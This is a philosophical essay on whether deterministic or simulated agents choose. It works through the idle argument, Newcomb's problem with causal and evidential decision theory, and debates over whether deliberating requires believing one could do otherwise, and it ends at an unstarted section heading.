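# Whether deterministic and simulated agents choose, and what this means for deliberation

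## Determinism, prediction, deliberation and choice

A chess program with no random element lists the legal moves in a position, traces possible continuations of each, scores the positions at the end of those lines and plays the move with the best score. Given the same position and settings, it will play the same move again, so anyone with a second copy could find out the move beforehand. The program chose in the sense that its comparison selected one of about thirty legal moves, but in another sense it seems not to have chosen, because only one move was going to come out.

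Philosophers have long raised the same doubt about people. If the past and the laws of nature settle what a person will do, then someone weighing a job offer is in the same position as the chess program, but has more parts. This raises the questions of whether such weighing amounts to choosing, what a person who accepts determinism can consistently believe while doing it, and how anyone should compare actions when only one of them will occur. Much of the difficulty comes from confusing separate ideas, most often determinism and predictability.

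### Determinism and predictability

Determinism is the thesis that a full description of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, logically entails everything that happens later. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, this leaves only one way for things to go on. The description has to cover the whole world. Suppose a woman looks up, notices a bright star and stays outside a little longer. A month earlier, the starlight she saw was still outside the solar system, so no description of the solar system alone at that time would have settled what she did.

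Nobody knows whether determinism is true. Many physicists reject it because of quantum mechanics, but some versions of quantum theory are deterministic. Philosophers therefore usually ask what would follow for choice if determinism were true.

An event is predictable for a given predictor to the extent that the predictor's information and computing power allow a correct forecast. The predictor can be a person or a device, and can use simulation or any other method. The French mathematician Laplace blurred the difference between predictability and determinism in 1820, when he illustrated determinism with an intelligence that knows every force and position in nature and is uncertain of nothing. No intelligence inside a world like ours could calculate the future this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that, for finite forecasters, "predictability and determinism are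 simply not logically connected at all".

A deterministic process can be unpredictable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes an idealised billiard table with a rounded obstacle on it. The table has no friction and every collision obeys Newton's laws, so the ball's starting position and direction fix its whole path. But each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences, and two shots that start out very close together soon follow very different paths. A forecaster who measures the opening shot with even a tiny error will therefore lose track of the ball. Random processes, in turn, can be predictable in aggregate. If a device produces heads or tails by a truly random process, no law determines any single result, yet a forecast of at least 400 heads in a thousand runs will fail less than once in a billion attempts.

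A deterministic program always gives the same output from the same input and internal state. Whether a program is deterministic does not depend on whether the world is. The chess program can run deterministically in a world full of chance, provided its hardware is large enough for chance events among its particles to average out. Conversely, a program in a fully deterministic world could break ties between moves by reading electrical noise in its circuits. It might play differently on two occasions from the same position and settings, even though the complete physical state of the circuits determined the move each time.

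Deterministic programs can also surprise people. Tomasik (2014), in an essay on free will, describes an imaginary robot called Willy that uses pseudorandom numbers to weight its rewards. A starting value, the seed, determines every number, but an onlooker who lacks the seed cannot predict the next one. One day the weights give an expected reward of 0.95 for greeting the experimenter, 0.6 for feeding a rabbit and 0.45 for smashing a cookie jar, so Willy greets the experimenter. The next day the weights are different and Willy smashes the jar.

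### Two meanings of "simulated agent"

An agent may exist only as a computation. The chess program is one example, and one can imagine a whole person who runs on a computer and isn't a copy of anyone. But people also speak of simulating an agent when they run a copy or model of it to find out what it will do. For example, a chess player might run her opponent's program overnight on the position she expects to face in the morning.

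The overnight run is a simulation in this predictive sense because its purpose is to find out what an agent will do. That agent may be a program or a human being, and the model may be too crude to do any weighing. If the model is very detailed, the run might itself be an agent that exists only as a computation, so a single case can fit both descriptions. But the worry about an agent that is only a computation is whether a computation can choose, while the worry about an agent simulated in advance is whether a choice still counts as one when somebody else already has the answer.

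### Deliberating and predicting

Deliberation is weighing possible actions to decide which to do, and an option is an action the agent treats as available while deciding. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, adopts a similar definition from Derk Pereboom: an active process of figuring out what to do from among mutually incompatible alternatives. Caruso also cites Richard Taylor's 1966 remark that deliberation has "as its aim or goal a decision to act". Prediction, by contrast, aims only at a belief about which action will happen.

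A tennis player may expect to lose tomorrow's match because she has concluded that her opponent is better, or because she has decided to lose. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) distinguishes the two cases by the kind of reasons involved. She predicts a loss from evidence about whether she will lose, a question one could ask about anybody. She decides whether *to* lose, which only she can settle for herself, based on what she takes to count for or against losing.

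Predictions can influence decisions. The player might throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and would rather save her strength. But a prediction cannot replace a decision. Hieronymi imagines neuroscientists who put a chip in a volunteer's brain and tell him that they will send him for a walk at lunchtime. He believes them, so he predicts that he will walk. That prediction alone will not get him out of his chair. To walk intentionally, he still has to decide to, and he will decide because of the fresh air or the exercise, not because of the evidence about the chip.

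By this test the chess program's search resembles deliberation, because its scores measure how good each move is for winning, not how likely the program is to play it. A separate program that guessed the moves from past games would only be a predictor, even if it were right every time. Whether the resemblance is enough for the search to count as choosing depends on what structure choice requires.

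### Why a fixed result does not make deliberation idle

Fatalism is the thesis that certain events will happen no matter what anyone does. People often take determinism to imply fatalism, and conclude that there is no point in deliberating. Ancient philosophers called this reasoning the idle argument. Cicero's *De Fato* (printed in Latin and English by the Logic Museum) presents it as advice to a sick man. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor.

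The error in the idle argument lies in the words "whether or not". Open Education Alberta's *Determinism* illustrates this with a pot of water. A pot fated to boil at 11:22 will boil then even if someone tries to empty it at 11:21. In a deterministic world, by contrast, the pot boils at 11:22 because somebody has put it on the heat, and without the heat it would not have boiled. The Stoic Chrysippus, who believed in fate, made much the same reply in the third century BC. He argued that Milo cannot wrestle at Olympia "whether or not he has an opponent", since wrestling takes two, and that if Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he is also fated to sleep with a woman. In the same way, calling the doctor is as much fated as recovering. The idle argument fails because it needs to infer "you would have recovered without the doctor" from "you will recover", and that does not follow.

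Deliberation has the same role in the argument as the doctor. The past fixes the decision through deliberation, which is one of the decision's causes. If the chess program played the first legal move on its list instead of comparing moves, it would play different and mostly worse moves. When Willy's experimenter adds a large penalty for being scolded to the reward formula, Willy stops smashing jars, but starts again when she leaves for a conference in Germany.

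The idle argument is persuasive partly because it names only very remote causes. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900, together with the laws, entails that Ted will fetch a beer this afternoon. That description makes it sound as if Ted had nothing to do with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists nearby causes that look like Ted's reasons for getting a beer: the game is on, he is a bit thirsty, and he enjoyed doing this on other Saturdays.

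Deliberating is pointless when the outcome does not depend on it, and Hieronymi points out that this is a separate matter from whether the outcome is certain. Someone with a genetic condition may face a 30% chance of a terminal illness that nothing she does will change. The outcome is uncertain, and deliberating about whether to have the illness is useless anyway. Another person may be certain that she will take a job because she is certain that she will decide to, and then her taking it still depends on the decision. (Philosophers dispute whether she can be that certain while she is still making up her mind.)

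Chrysippus's reply shows that deliberation affects what happens, but leaves open whether the deliberation itself could have gone another way. Carneades, a sceptic of the following century, thought the idle argument poor and pressed this point instead. He argued that if everything has antecedent causes, then necessity produces everything and nothing is in our power. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022), however, defends a version of the idle argument given by the Aristotelian philosopher Alexander, while granting that many of his other arguments against the Stoics fail.

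### Options, states and expected value

The same mistake can occur in ordinary planning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he should not study for an exam because studying is wasted effort whether or not he is going to pass. He treats the result as settled regardless of whether he studies, but studying raises his chances of passing.

Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, has a way of guarding against this. A decision problem consists of options, states (the ways the world might be, of which exactly one is actual) and outcomes (what the agent gets from each option in each state). Each outcome has a utility U, a number for how much the agent values it. The expected value of an option A is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

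EV(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

The sum runs over all the states S, and the agent should take an option whose expected value is at least as high as any other's. A simpler method gives each state one probability for all options, but the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds that this method requires the states to be independent of the acts. The student's table breaks this rule. Decision theorists disagree, however, about what "P(S if A)" and "independent" mean.

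Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, set out the version due to the philosopher David Lewis. Its states are hypotheses about what each option would bring about, and each hypothesis K is a bundle of counterfactuals, statements about what would happen if something were the case that may not be the case. One such hypothesis for the student is "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not". The agent has no influence over which hypothesis is true, so each keeps the same probability whichever option is under review:

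CDT: EV(A) = Σ P(K) × U(outcome of A given K)

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action that, taken as evidence, indicates the highest expected value. It uses ordinary conditional probabilities, where P(S | A) is the probability of S and A together divided by the probability of A:

EDT: EV(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

The two rules agree for the student, since studying causes passing and is also evidence of it. They can disagree when one thing is evidence for another without causing it. For example, if a coin has an unknown bias, heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will land heads, but doesn't cause it to.

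### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a decision problem in which an agent's own action is evidence of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday a reliable predictor forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it forecast that the agent would take both. The agent knows all this.

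| | Forecast: one box (opaque box full) | Forecast: two boxes (opaque box empty) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about people who take one box and about people who take two, and let utility equal dollars. EDT then gives:

One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

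So an agent who follows EDT takes one box. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) does the same calculation for a predictor that is 90% accurate and gets 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. With these prizes, taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than chance.

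For CDT, let p be the probability that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change yesterday's forecast, so p is the same in both lines:

One box: 1,000,000 × p

Two boxes: 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

On the causal calculation, the expected payoff from taking both boxes is $1,000 higher than from taking one, whatever p is. An agent who fully expects to take both boxes may well set p at 0.01. The agent will then expect only $11,000 from taking both, which is still more than the $10,000 expected from taking one.

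The argument for taking both boxes resembles the student's argument for not studying, since taking both is better whether the box is full or empty. A defender of CDT can answer that studying causes passing, whereas taking one box does not put money in it. The usual objection is that people who take one box end up rich. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem is an unusual situation that rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on CDT notes that some of them grant that it would be rational, before the prediction, to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but hold that taking one box is irrational when the time comes. Philosophers still disagree when the predictor is perfectly accurate. Some think the choice is then between a million dollars and a thousand. Others think an agent who takes one box has still given up $1,000, and a few conclude that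 the agent has no free choice left to make.

Not all evidential decision theorists want to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that whatever lets the predictor forecast a rational agent's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. On their view, once she has examined those in deliberation, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. Huttegger reports Brian Skyrms's finding that, on a natural model of deliberation, the agent can get stuck partway, with neither option looking better to her. Huttegger's own models avoid this problem, though he concedes that they do not reconcile the two theories in every case.

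Other theorists start from how the predictor makes its forecast. The predictor might have run a copy of the agent's decision procedure, in which case, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Newcomb's Problem*, the output of a single algorithm affects both the forecast and the actual decision. An agent who follows functional decision theory (FDT) chooses the output of its decision procedure that would be best wherever that procedure is run or predicted, and so takes one box.

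Determinism complicates these calculations. If the actual past and the laws fix both the forecast and the choice, they permit only one of the four cells in the table. Sandgren and Williamson do not think that this alone should change how the agent reasons. A person who believes in determinism knows that some of the outcomes would violate the laws, but she usually does not know which ones, and until she does she should take all of them seriously.

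## Whether deliberating requires believing that one could do otherwise

A determinist weighing a job offer treats accepting and declining as two options, although she believes that the past and the laws of nature permit only one of them. Several philosophers have argued that she contradicts herself. If they are right, nobody who accepts determinism can deliberate rationally. Deliberation-compatibilists hold that one can deliberate rationally while believing that the past already determines one's action. The dispute doesn't depend on whether determinism is true, because it is about what a deliberator has to believe.

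### The inconsistency argument

Peter van Inwagen gave the best-known version of the argument in 1983, and Richard Taylor and Carl Ginet had defended similar ones in the 1960s. Applied to the job offer, it runs as follows:

1. Anyone who deliberates about whether to accept or decline believes that she can accept and believes that she can decline.
2. If determinism is true, she can do only what the past and the laws lead her to do, which is one of the two.
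3. A determinist who understands this believes that she can do only one of the two.
4. So a determinist who deliberates about the offer has inconsistent beliefs.

In step 3, she believes that one of the two options, accepting or declining, is closed to her even taken by itself. This is stronger than the trivial belief that she cannot do both at once. Inconsistent beliefs of this kind are supposed to make deliberation irrational. Cohen's *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation* gives the example of a man who knows that he cannot fly to Mars, and who therefore cannot rationally deliberate about whether to fly there. Van Inwagen wrote that all those who reject free will condemn themselves to "a life of perpetual logical inconsistency" (quoted in Kapitan 1986, *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*).

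E. J. Coffman and Ted Warfield named the first premise the belief in ability thesis in 2005. They define deliberating as trying "to choose what to do from among a number of incompatible courses of action", under certain conditions. Pećnjak and Anić (2026), in *A Note on Determinism and Deliberation*, object that on this definition deliberation begins only after the weighing is over, and they count the weighing as part of it. Coffman and Warfield's narrower definition makes the first premise easier to accept. A woman can compare two jobs before she knows whether either is on offer, but trying to choose one of them seems to presuppose that she could take it.

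Taylor and Ginet based their arguments for the premise on agency. According to Taylor, a deliberator has to regard her eventual action as up to her, and she cannot do that if she thinks that conditions outside her control will produce her choice. Ginet argued that she must believe her choice will be effective, and that determinism makes all choices ineffective. Kapitan replies that the ineffective choices in Ginet's examples, which involve a prisoner and a child in an amusement park, make no difference to what happens. A determinist need not think that her own choices are like that, just as she need not accept the idle argument, because she can regard her choices as essential links in the causal chain that leads to her action.

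Someone could also resist the second premise. On some accounts of "can", a person can do whatever she would do if she chose to, and in that sense a determinist can believe that she is able to accept and able to decline. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that a determinist who reasonably holds such an account has no inconsistent beliefs, even if the account is false. He therefore asks the question about what he calls leeway sceptics, who believe that they never have real alternatives. Cohen avoids the same complication by stipulating that a rational deliberator has no false belief about whether determinism rules out the ability to do otherwise, and by assuming that it does.

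The most direct way to answer the argument is to reject its second premise, but this requires defending a disputed account of "can". Most recent deliberation-compatibilists instead reject the first premise.

### The soldier and the two doors

Taylor supported the first premise with the case of a soldier who knows he has no choice but to obey the army's daily orders about bearing arms. Today's order has already been posted, but he doesn't know whether it requires him to arm himself. Even so, it would make no sense for him to deliberate about whether to do so.

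In van Inwagen's case, a man is in a room with two doors. He believes that one is unlocked and the other is locked and impassable, but he has no idea which is which. Nearly everyone in the debate agrees that he can't rationally deliberate about which door to leave by, and Chevarie-Cossette lists only one dissenter, Karen Nielsen. Dana Nelkin, a deliberation-compatibilist, adds that the man can still deliberate about which door to try, or which handle to jiggle.

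Van Inwagen and Taylor explain both cases in the same way. The soldier does not believe both that he can arm himself and that he can go unarmed, and the man in the room does not believe of each door that he can leave by it. If this explanation is right, deliberators must believe that they can perform each option, as the first premise requires.

A determinist is also in much the same position as the man in the room. She believes that every option but one is closed to her, and she usually doesn't know which one is open. If the man can't deliberate about which door to leave by, it is hard to see how the determinist can deliberate about anything.

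### Open as far as the agent can tell

Kapitan's reply to the inconsistency argument starts with a hiker who stops at a fork in the path. When a companion asks whether he can take either branch, the hiker says that he can, depending on which he chooses. He cannot yet tell which he will take, and he is not aware of anything that will cause him to take one or the other. As far as he can tell, he says, it is entirely up to him. Kapitan takes "as far as he can tell" to mean that the hiker regards both paths as open relative to what he believes. The hiker need not have any view about whether they are open relative to every fact about the past.

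On Kapitan's analysis, an agent regards an action as open when she presumes that she would perform it if and only if she chose to, and that nothing she believes is sufficient for her performing it or for her not performing it. The second presumption is a version of what philosophers call epistemic openness, in which the agent's present knowledge neither establishes nor rules out that she will perform the action. Kapitan uses belief instead of knowledge because knowledge would make too many actions count as open. For example, a man may believe, but not know, that he will not fly to Copenhagen tomorrow, since an emergency could still call him there. Flying is consistent with what he knows, but he does not treat it as an option.

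A second example shows why Kapitan writes of what an agent *presumes* about her beliefs. Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three. By 2:44 the day's business has distracted him from this plan, and he starts wondering whether to play golf or go bowling at three. He still believes that he will go bowling, as he would admit if his secretary reminded him, but he is not aware of this belief, so golf seems open to him.

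Kapitan uses this analysis to explain where the inconsistency argument goes wrong. A determinist believes that whatever she does is already determined, but she does not believe that accepting the job in particular is determined, or that declining it is. Similarly, someone can believe that one ticket in a raffle is the winner without believing it of any particular ticket. The argument therefore needs her to believe, as a deliberator, that each option is undetermined, and Kapitan thinks nobody has shown that she does. Lacking a belief that an action is determined is different from believing that it is undetermined, and he suspects that the argument appeals to people partly because they confuse the two.

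Kapitan tests the analysis on Nadia, who is in an ice cream shop. She would eat chocolate if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste, fears a rash, and believes that these things will cause her not to choose it. So she doesn't deliberate about chocolate, even though she accepts that she could have it if she asked. This leaves 32 flavours. Now suppose an astrologer has convinced her that she is already determined not to choose one of them, without saying which. On van Inwagen's view, she can no longer deliberate about the whole range, and Kapitan thinks it absurd that she should have to go without ice cream. She is hungry, she has likes and dislikes, and thinking about the flavours is how she will pick a good one. He says the same even if she believes that the past determines her to choose exactly one flavour, without knowing which. He admits that intuitions clash here.

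The two-door case shows that a deliberator needs more than epistemic openness. Leaving by either door is consistent with everything the man believes, yet he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. The case doesn't refute Kapitan's account, as he noted in 1986, because the account requires another presumption, which the man lacks. He doesn't presume that he would leave by the left door if he chose to, because the door might be locked.

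### Pereboom's two conditions

Later deliberation-compatibilists developed this answer. Nelkin holds that rational deliberators must see their deliberation as explaining why they take one alternative rather than another. A diner's deliberation over the menu might explain why she ordered an appetizer rather than a salad. But if the man in the locked room gets out through the left door, his deliberation may explain why he tried that door first, but not why it opened and the other would not have.

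Derk Pereboom states two separate conditions, which Caruso adopts. To deliberate rationally among several distinct actions, an agent must meet both for every action on the list:

- **Epistemic openness.** She is not certain that she will perform the action and not certain that she will not. In addition, her performing it is consistent with every proposition that is settled for her in the context, or, if it is inconsistent with one of them, she does not believe that it is.
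- **Deliberative efficacy.** She believes that if her deliberation led her to judge this action best, then, under normal conditions, she would perform it on the basis of that deliberation.

A proposition is settled for an agent when she believes it and disregards any doubt she has about it, for example to get on with deliberating. The first condition excludes only certainty about what she will do, so it still allows her to assign her actions intermediate probabilities.

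The efficacy condition separates the determinist from the man in the room. The determinist with the job offer can believe both "if I judged it best to accept, I would accept" and "if I judged it best to decline, I would decline". Both statements can be true even if the past allows her to reach only one of those judgements. The man in the room cannot believe both of the corresponding statements about his doors, since he knows one statement is false. The soldier can't believe both statements about his own options either, because he will follow the order whatever he thinks best.

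Pereboom's words "under normal conditions" allow for weakness of will. Cohen imagines a millionaire deciding how much of her income to give to charity, who suspects that she will give less than she ought to. She can deliberate rationally even though she does not expect to act on her best judgement, so a condition that required her to be sure of acting on it would wrongly exclude her.

Chevarie-Cossette thinks that even the amended condition requires too much belief. Suppose James is deciding which of two streets to take to work. He has no belief about whether either is blocked, but he assumes for practical purposes that both are passable, and this is perfectly rational. If so, he can deliberate without believing that he can take each street or that his choice will be effective, as long as he doesn't believe the opposite. This weakens the first premise of the inconsistency argument but doesn't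 refute it, since a leeway sceptic does believe the opposite.

Caruso offers himself as evidence for deliberation-compatibilism. One morning he deliberated about what to wear, considering the weather and whom he might meet, while believing that causes beyond his control determined his actions. He says he is more certain of these two facts than of any philosophical argument to the contrary. They show that determinists deliberate, which van Inwagen never denied. Whether Caruso deliberated *rationally* depends on whether his beliefs were consistent, and to show that they were, he needs Pereboom's two conditions to be sufficient.

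### Cohen's manipulation argument

Cohen tries to show that the conditions compatibilists have proposed are not enough for rational deliberation. He concedes that the belief in ability thesis appears to be false, so his argument does not rest on the first premise. Instead, he describes a deliberator who meets all of these conditions and who, he argues, still cannot deliberate rationally.

Betty has two buttons in front of her. If she presses the left one she will receive $1,000, and if she presses the right one the charity Oxfam will receive it. She has debts to pay, but she believes that Oxfam would spend the money on people much worse off than she is. She knows that she often acts from self-interest, though not always. She also believes that a team of neuroscientists has already tossed a coin to settle which button she will press. While she deliberates, they will use a radio-like device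 either to strengthen her self-interest for a moment, in which case she will decide to press the left button and press it, or to weaken it, in which case she will decide on the right button and press that. They will not change her judgement about which button she has most reason to press. Cohen sets out the four possibilities, in each of which the scientists get the result they want:

| | Betty judges that she has most reason to press left | Betty judges that she has most reason to press right |
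|---|---|---|
| Scientists strengthen her self-interest | She presses left | She presses left |
| Scientists weaken her self-interest | She presses right | She presses right |

Betty does not know which way the coin fell, so both buttons are epistemically open to her. Cohen argues that she also meets the efficacy condition. She believes that she might act against her judgement, and therefore that her present conditions are not normal, so she can still believe that under normal conditions she would press whichever button she judged best. Cohen compares her with Brian, who is supervising a children's birthday party and wondering whether to help a friend move furniture afterwards. Brian thinks he ought to help, but suspects that the party will leave him too selfish to do so. He can still deliberate about whether to help, and in Cohen's view the only notable difference between him and Betty is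 where the selfishness comes from.

Cohen relies on a principle he calls Causal Influence to show that Betty cannot deliberate rationally. Suppose somebody believes that another agent will do one of two things, that one would be causally sufficient for a certain event and the other for its not happening, and that she can't contribute to which the agent does. Then, according to the principle, she cannot rationally deliberate about whether to permit the event. Cohen's example is Alex, who is watching billiards live on television. If the player strikes the cue ball to the left, the 14 ball will go in, and if he strikes it to the right, the 7 ball will. Alex can't affect the shot from home, so he can't deliberate about which ball to let into the pocket. Betty likewise has no influence on the scientists, and their decision is sufficient for her pressing one button or the other.

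Cohen then changes the story step by step. In the second case, Betty believes that neuroscientists tossed their coin long ago and programmed her at the beginning of her life. In the third, she believes that her community's training practices shaped her reasoning in a way that determines which button she will press. In the fourth, she believes only that determinism is true and that she is an ordinary person with an ordinary upbringing. Cohen finds no relevant difference between any case and the next. He concludes that Betty cannot deliberate rationally in any of them, and that the best explanation is her belief that factors beyond her control will determine what she does. He suggests that, more fundamentally, a rational deliberator must not believe that she fails to be the source of her action. In his sense, she is not the source of an action that is determined by factors beyond her control.

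The argument is modeled on one that Pereboom used about moral responsibility. In Pereboom's first case, neuroscientists manipulate Professor Plum into deciding to kill White. In his last, ordinary determinism leads Plum to the same decision. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases. Cohen believes that the two arguments either both succeed or both fail, which is awkward for Pereboom, who accepts the argument about responsibility but rejects the conclusion about deliberation.

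### Replies to Cohen

A compatibilist can respond by starting from ordinary determinism, where Betty seems able to deliberate, and working backwards to the neuroscientists. Caruso does this and concludes that she can deliberate rationally in all four cases. He rejects the comparison with Alex because Alex's decisions have no effect on the billiard table, whereas Betty presses a button because she decides to. Caruso argues that deliberation requires only that the causal chain pass through the agent's own "agential structures" and that the action result from her decision. Cohen had foreseen this reply. He wrote that one could exempt the agent's own decisions from the Causal Influence principle. He found this exemption ad hoc but did not expect his opponents to agree, and Caruso does not.

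Caruso also denies that Cohen's argument and Pereboom's must be accepted or rejected together. He thinks that responsibility, in the sense of deserving blame or praise simply for what one has done, requires more control than deliberation. Cohen replies that separating the two kinds of control would, surprisingly, allow a woman to deliberate rationally about which action to perform while knowing that it is not up to her which one she performs. Caruso has to accept this consequence if "up to her" means that nothing beyond her control determines the action, and he is willing to accept it.

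Cohen's table suggests a better reply than Caruso's. In each row, Betty presses the same button whatever she judges best. Someone who merely believes in determinism is not usually in this position, since she can believe that a different judgement would have led her to a different action. Cohen could stipulate that Betty's judgement also makes no difference to what she does in his fourth case, but that case would then no longer be ordinary determinism. The first and last cases therefore differ in a relevant way that does not depend on whether other people control Betty. Caruso's test misses this difference. The scientists' case meets his test because the chain of causes passes through Betty's decision, even though the scientists, rather than her assessment of the reasons, determine that decision.

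If this reply is right, Pereboom's efficacy condition needs repair. If a radio beam counts as abnormal, then a locked door presumably does too, and the man in van Inwagen's room could satisfy the condition as easily as Betty. One repair would be to require the agent to believe that, in her actual conditions, judging an action best would make her more likely to perform it. The millionaire and Brian can believe that, but Betty can't. This is close to Nelkin's requirement that deliberation should explain why the agent does one thing and not the other. Cohen thinks that Betty meets Nelkin's requirement because the shift in her self-interest is part of her deliberation, whoever causes it. But that shift works the same way whatever she concludes about the reasons.

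Widerker (2019), in *Pereboom's Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, calls Pereboom's defence the most elaborate and sophisticated so far but judges it unsuccessful. He objects that Pereboom cannot explain the relevant difference between a situation in which deliberating would be irrational and one in which a deliberation-compatibilist would consider it appropriate. The objection is serious because Pereboom added the efficacy condition to explain this kind of difference. But it does not affect the narrower point that a determinist can believe her judgement will make a difference, while the man in the room cannot.

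### Deciding to do what one may be unable to do

Chevarie-Cossette defends the other side with an argument about decisions. Deliberation aims at a decision, so one can deliberate rationally between two actions only if one could rationally decide on one of them. But something is wrong with deciding "I shall swim this afternoon, though I cannot". We make decisions in order to plan, and nobody can plan around a swim she believes is impossible. He thinks it is nearly as bad to decide "I cannot do one of these two things, I don't know which, but I shall do this one".

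His example is Skye, a leeway sceptic, who believes that she can do only what she will in fact do. She is deciding whether to run or swim. Once she has decided to run, she may predict that she will run and infer that she can. But for a moment before that inference, she has decided on something that, as far as she knows, she may well be unable to do. If she decides to visit her mother in a fortnight but suspects for a week that she won't go, then for that week she has a plan that she suspects she is unable to carry out. A non-sceptic with the same doubts can still believe that he is able to go, even if he might not.

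Chevarie-Cossette allows that it matters how many options are closed. Someone who knows that one of a hundred options is closed can decide rationally, but someone who knows that only one is available cannot. He takes the case of two options to be more like the second case. In Nadia's ice cream example, the astrologer closed one flavour out of 32, which Chevarie-Cossette could tolerate, whereas determinism closes 31.

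A sceptic can reply that the trouble with the swim is that deciding on it would achieve nothing, whereas Skye's decision to run will get her running. Chevarie-Cossette answers that the sceptic is then using "can" to mean "would if I decided to". In that sense people often can do otherwise, so leeway scepticism is false. If the sceptic replies that "can" has one sense for deliberation and another for freedom, Chevarie-Cossette calls that ad hoc.

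But the charge depends on treating Skye's "cannot" like the "cannot" of a locked door. She believes only that the past and the laws of nature rule out the option she will not take. If she suspects that she won't visit her mother, also suspecting that she cannot adds no new obstacle to the visit, and ordinary people make plans under the same doubts about themselves. The distinction between the two senses of "can" is therefore less arbitrary than Chevarie-Cossette makes it sound, although a sceptic who relies on it must stop saying without qualification that she cannot do otherwise. He has some sympathy with leeway scepticism himself and presents his argument as a problem that sceptics need to solve.

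### Levy's denial that deliberators need a belief in ability

Kapitan and Pereboom keep a version of the first premise. They agree that a deliberator must believe she can perform each option, in a suitably modest sense of "can". Van Inwagen claimed that all philosophers who had thought about deliberation agreed at least that one cannot deliberate about an act without believing it is possible to perform it. Levy, in *Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis*, argues that van Inwagen and the many philosophers who followed him are wrong. He denies that there is even a minimal, neutral form of the thesis that everyone should accept.

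In one of Nielsen's examples, a climber's hand is stuck under a boulder, nobody has come for days, and he can survive only by cutting the hand off with a pocket knife. He may doubt that he has the courage to do it, but it would still be irrational of him not to consider it. If he can deliberate despite that doubt, deliberation does not require believing that one is able to do what one is considering. The example is less effective against the weaker requirement that he not believe himself unable to do it. To challenge that requirement, the example would have to involve a climber who is convinced he cannot do it, and Chevarie-Cossette suggests that such a climber would really be deciding on something smaller, such as making the first cut.

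Levy (2006), in *Determinist deliberations*, had already argued that deliberation-compatibilists set themselves too easy a task, because they have to show that determinists can deliberate without great psychological strain as well as without inconsistent beliefs. He thought no case so far had shown that determinists could avoid the strain, and he offered his own, which Pećnjak and Anić quote. Sally is in a room with two doors, one locked and one unlocked, and she doesn't know which is which. She does know that a predictor who is always right about human decisions has forecast which door she will choose, and that the predicted door is the unlocked one. According to Levy, Sally can deliberate because she knows that which door she goes through depends on the result of her deliberation.

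Sally believes that one of the doors is locked, just as van Inwagen's man does. If that belief prevented him from deliberating, it should prevent her too. But the locked door is sure to be the one she doesn't choose, so she need not fear that it will frustrate her decision. This supports Kapitan's and Pereboom's diagnosis that the man's trouble is that his choice is likely to fail.

Whether Sally believes that each choice would succeed depends on how we read the counterfactual, because the lock is already in place when she chooses, as the money is in Newcomb's problem. Suppose that the right-hand door is the locked one. If we hold the lock fixed, she would fail to get out by choosing that door. If we suppose instead that the predictor would have forecast that choice, the door would have been unlocked and she would have got out. She believes that each choice would succeed only on the second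 reading. On the first, she believes only that the choice she actually makes will succeed, and Levy's verdict that she can deliberate would then count against Pereboom's efficacy condition as well as van Inwagen's thesis.

Anyone who follows Levy in entirely dropping the requirement of belief in ability needs another explanation of why nobody can rationally deliberate about flying to Mars. The obvious substitute is that a deliberator must not think her deliberation useless for getting the thing done. That explains the trip to Mars and the locked room, but it closely resembles the efficacy condition and likewise has to specify the right kind of usefulness. Chevarie-Cossette illustrates the problem with an eccentric dean who will give a man a job if the man deliberates about whether to accept it, although nobody has offered it to him. His deliberating would be very useful, but it would still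 be irrational as deliberation about accepting an offer.

Pećnjak and Anić reject Levy's verdict on Sally. They say she has no need to deliberate, because whichever door she grabs will be the unlocked one. That is true if she only wants to get out. But if one door leads to the garden and the other to the street, she has a reason to think about which she prefers, because grabbing one at random might take her to the wrong place.

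Pećnjak and Anić's main claim is more drastic: if determinism is true, no one deliberates, whatever anyone believes. They define deliberation as an extended process that the agent starts, controls and ends by her own effort. In a deterministic world, they argue, the initial state and the laws control the process, and the agent is only where it takes place. This makes van Inwagen's question about consistency secondary. Pećnjak and Anić grant that a determinist living in an indeterministic world could deliberate, despite her false belief. They add that people in a deterministic world may well have inconsistent beliefs, since what they believe is not up to them.

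The argument works only if being determined by earlier causes excludes being in control, and deliberation-compatibilists deny that. Pećnjak and Anić say they are not fatalists and agree that a different initial state or different laws could have led to a different outcome. But on their account, a woman whose actions are determined has not deliberated even if she spends an hour comparing two job offers and takes the better one, so they need another term for how she differs from someone who signs the first contract she sees.

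## Whether a deliberator can assign a probability to their own action

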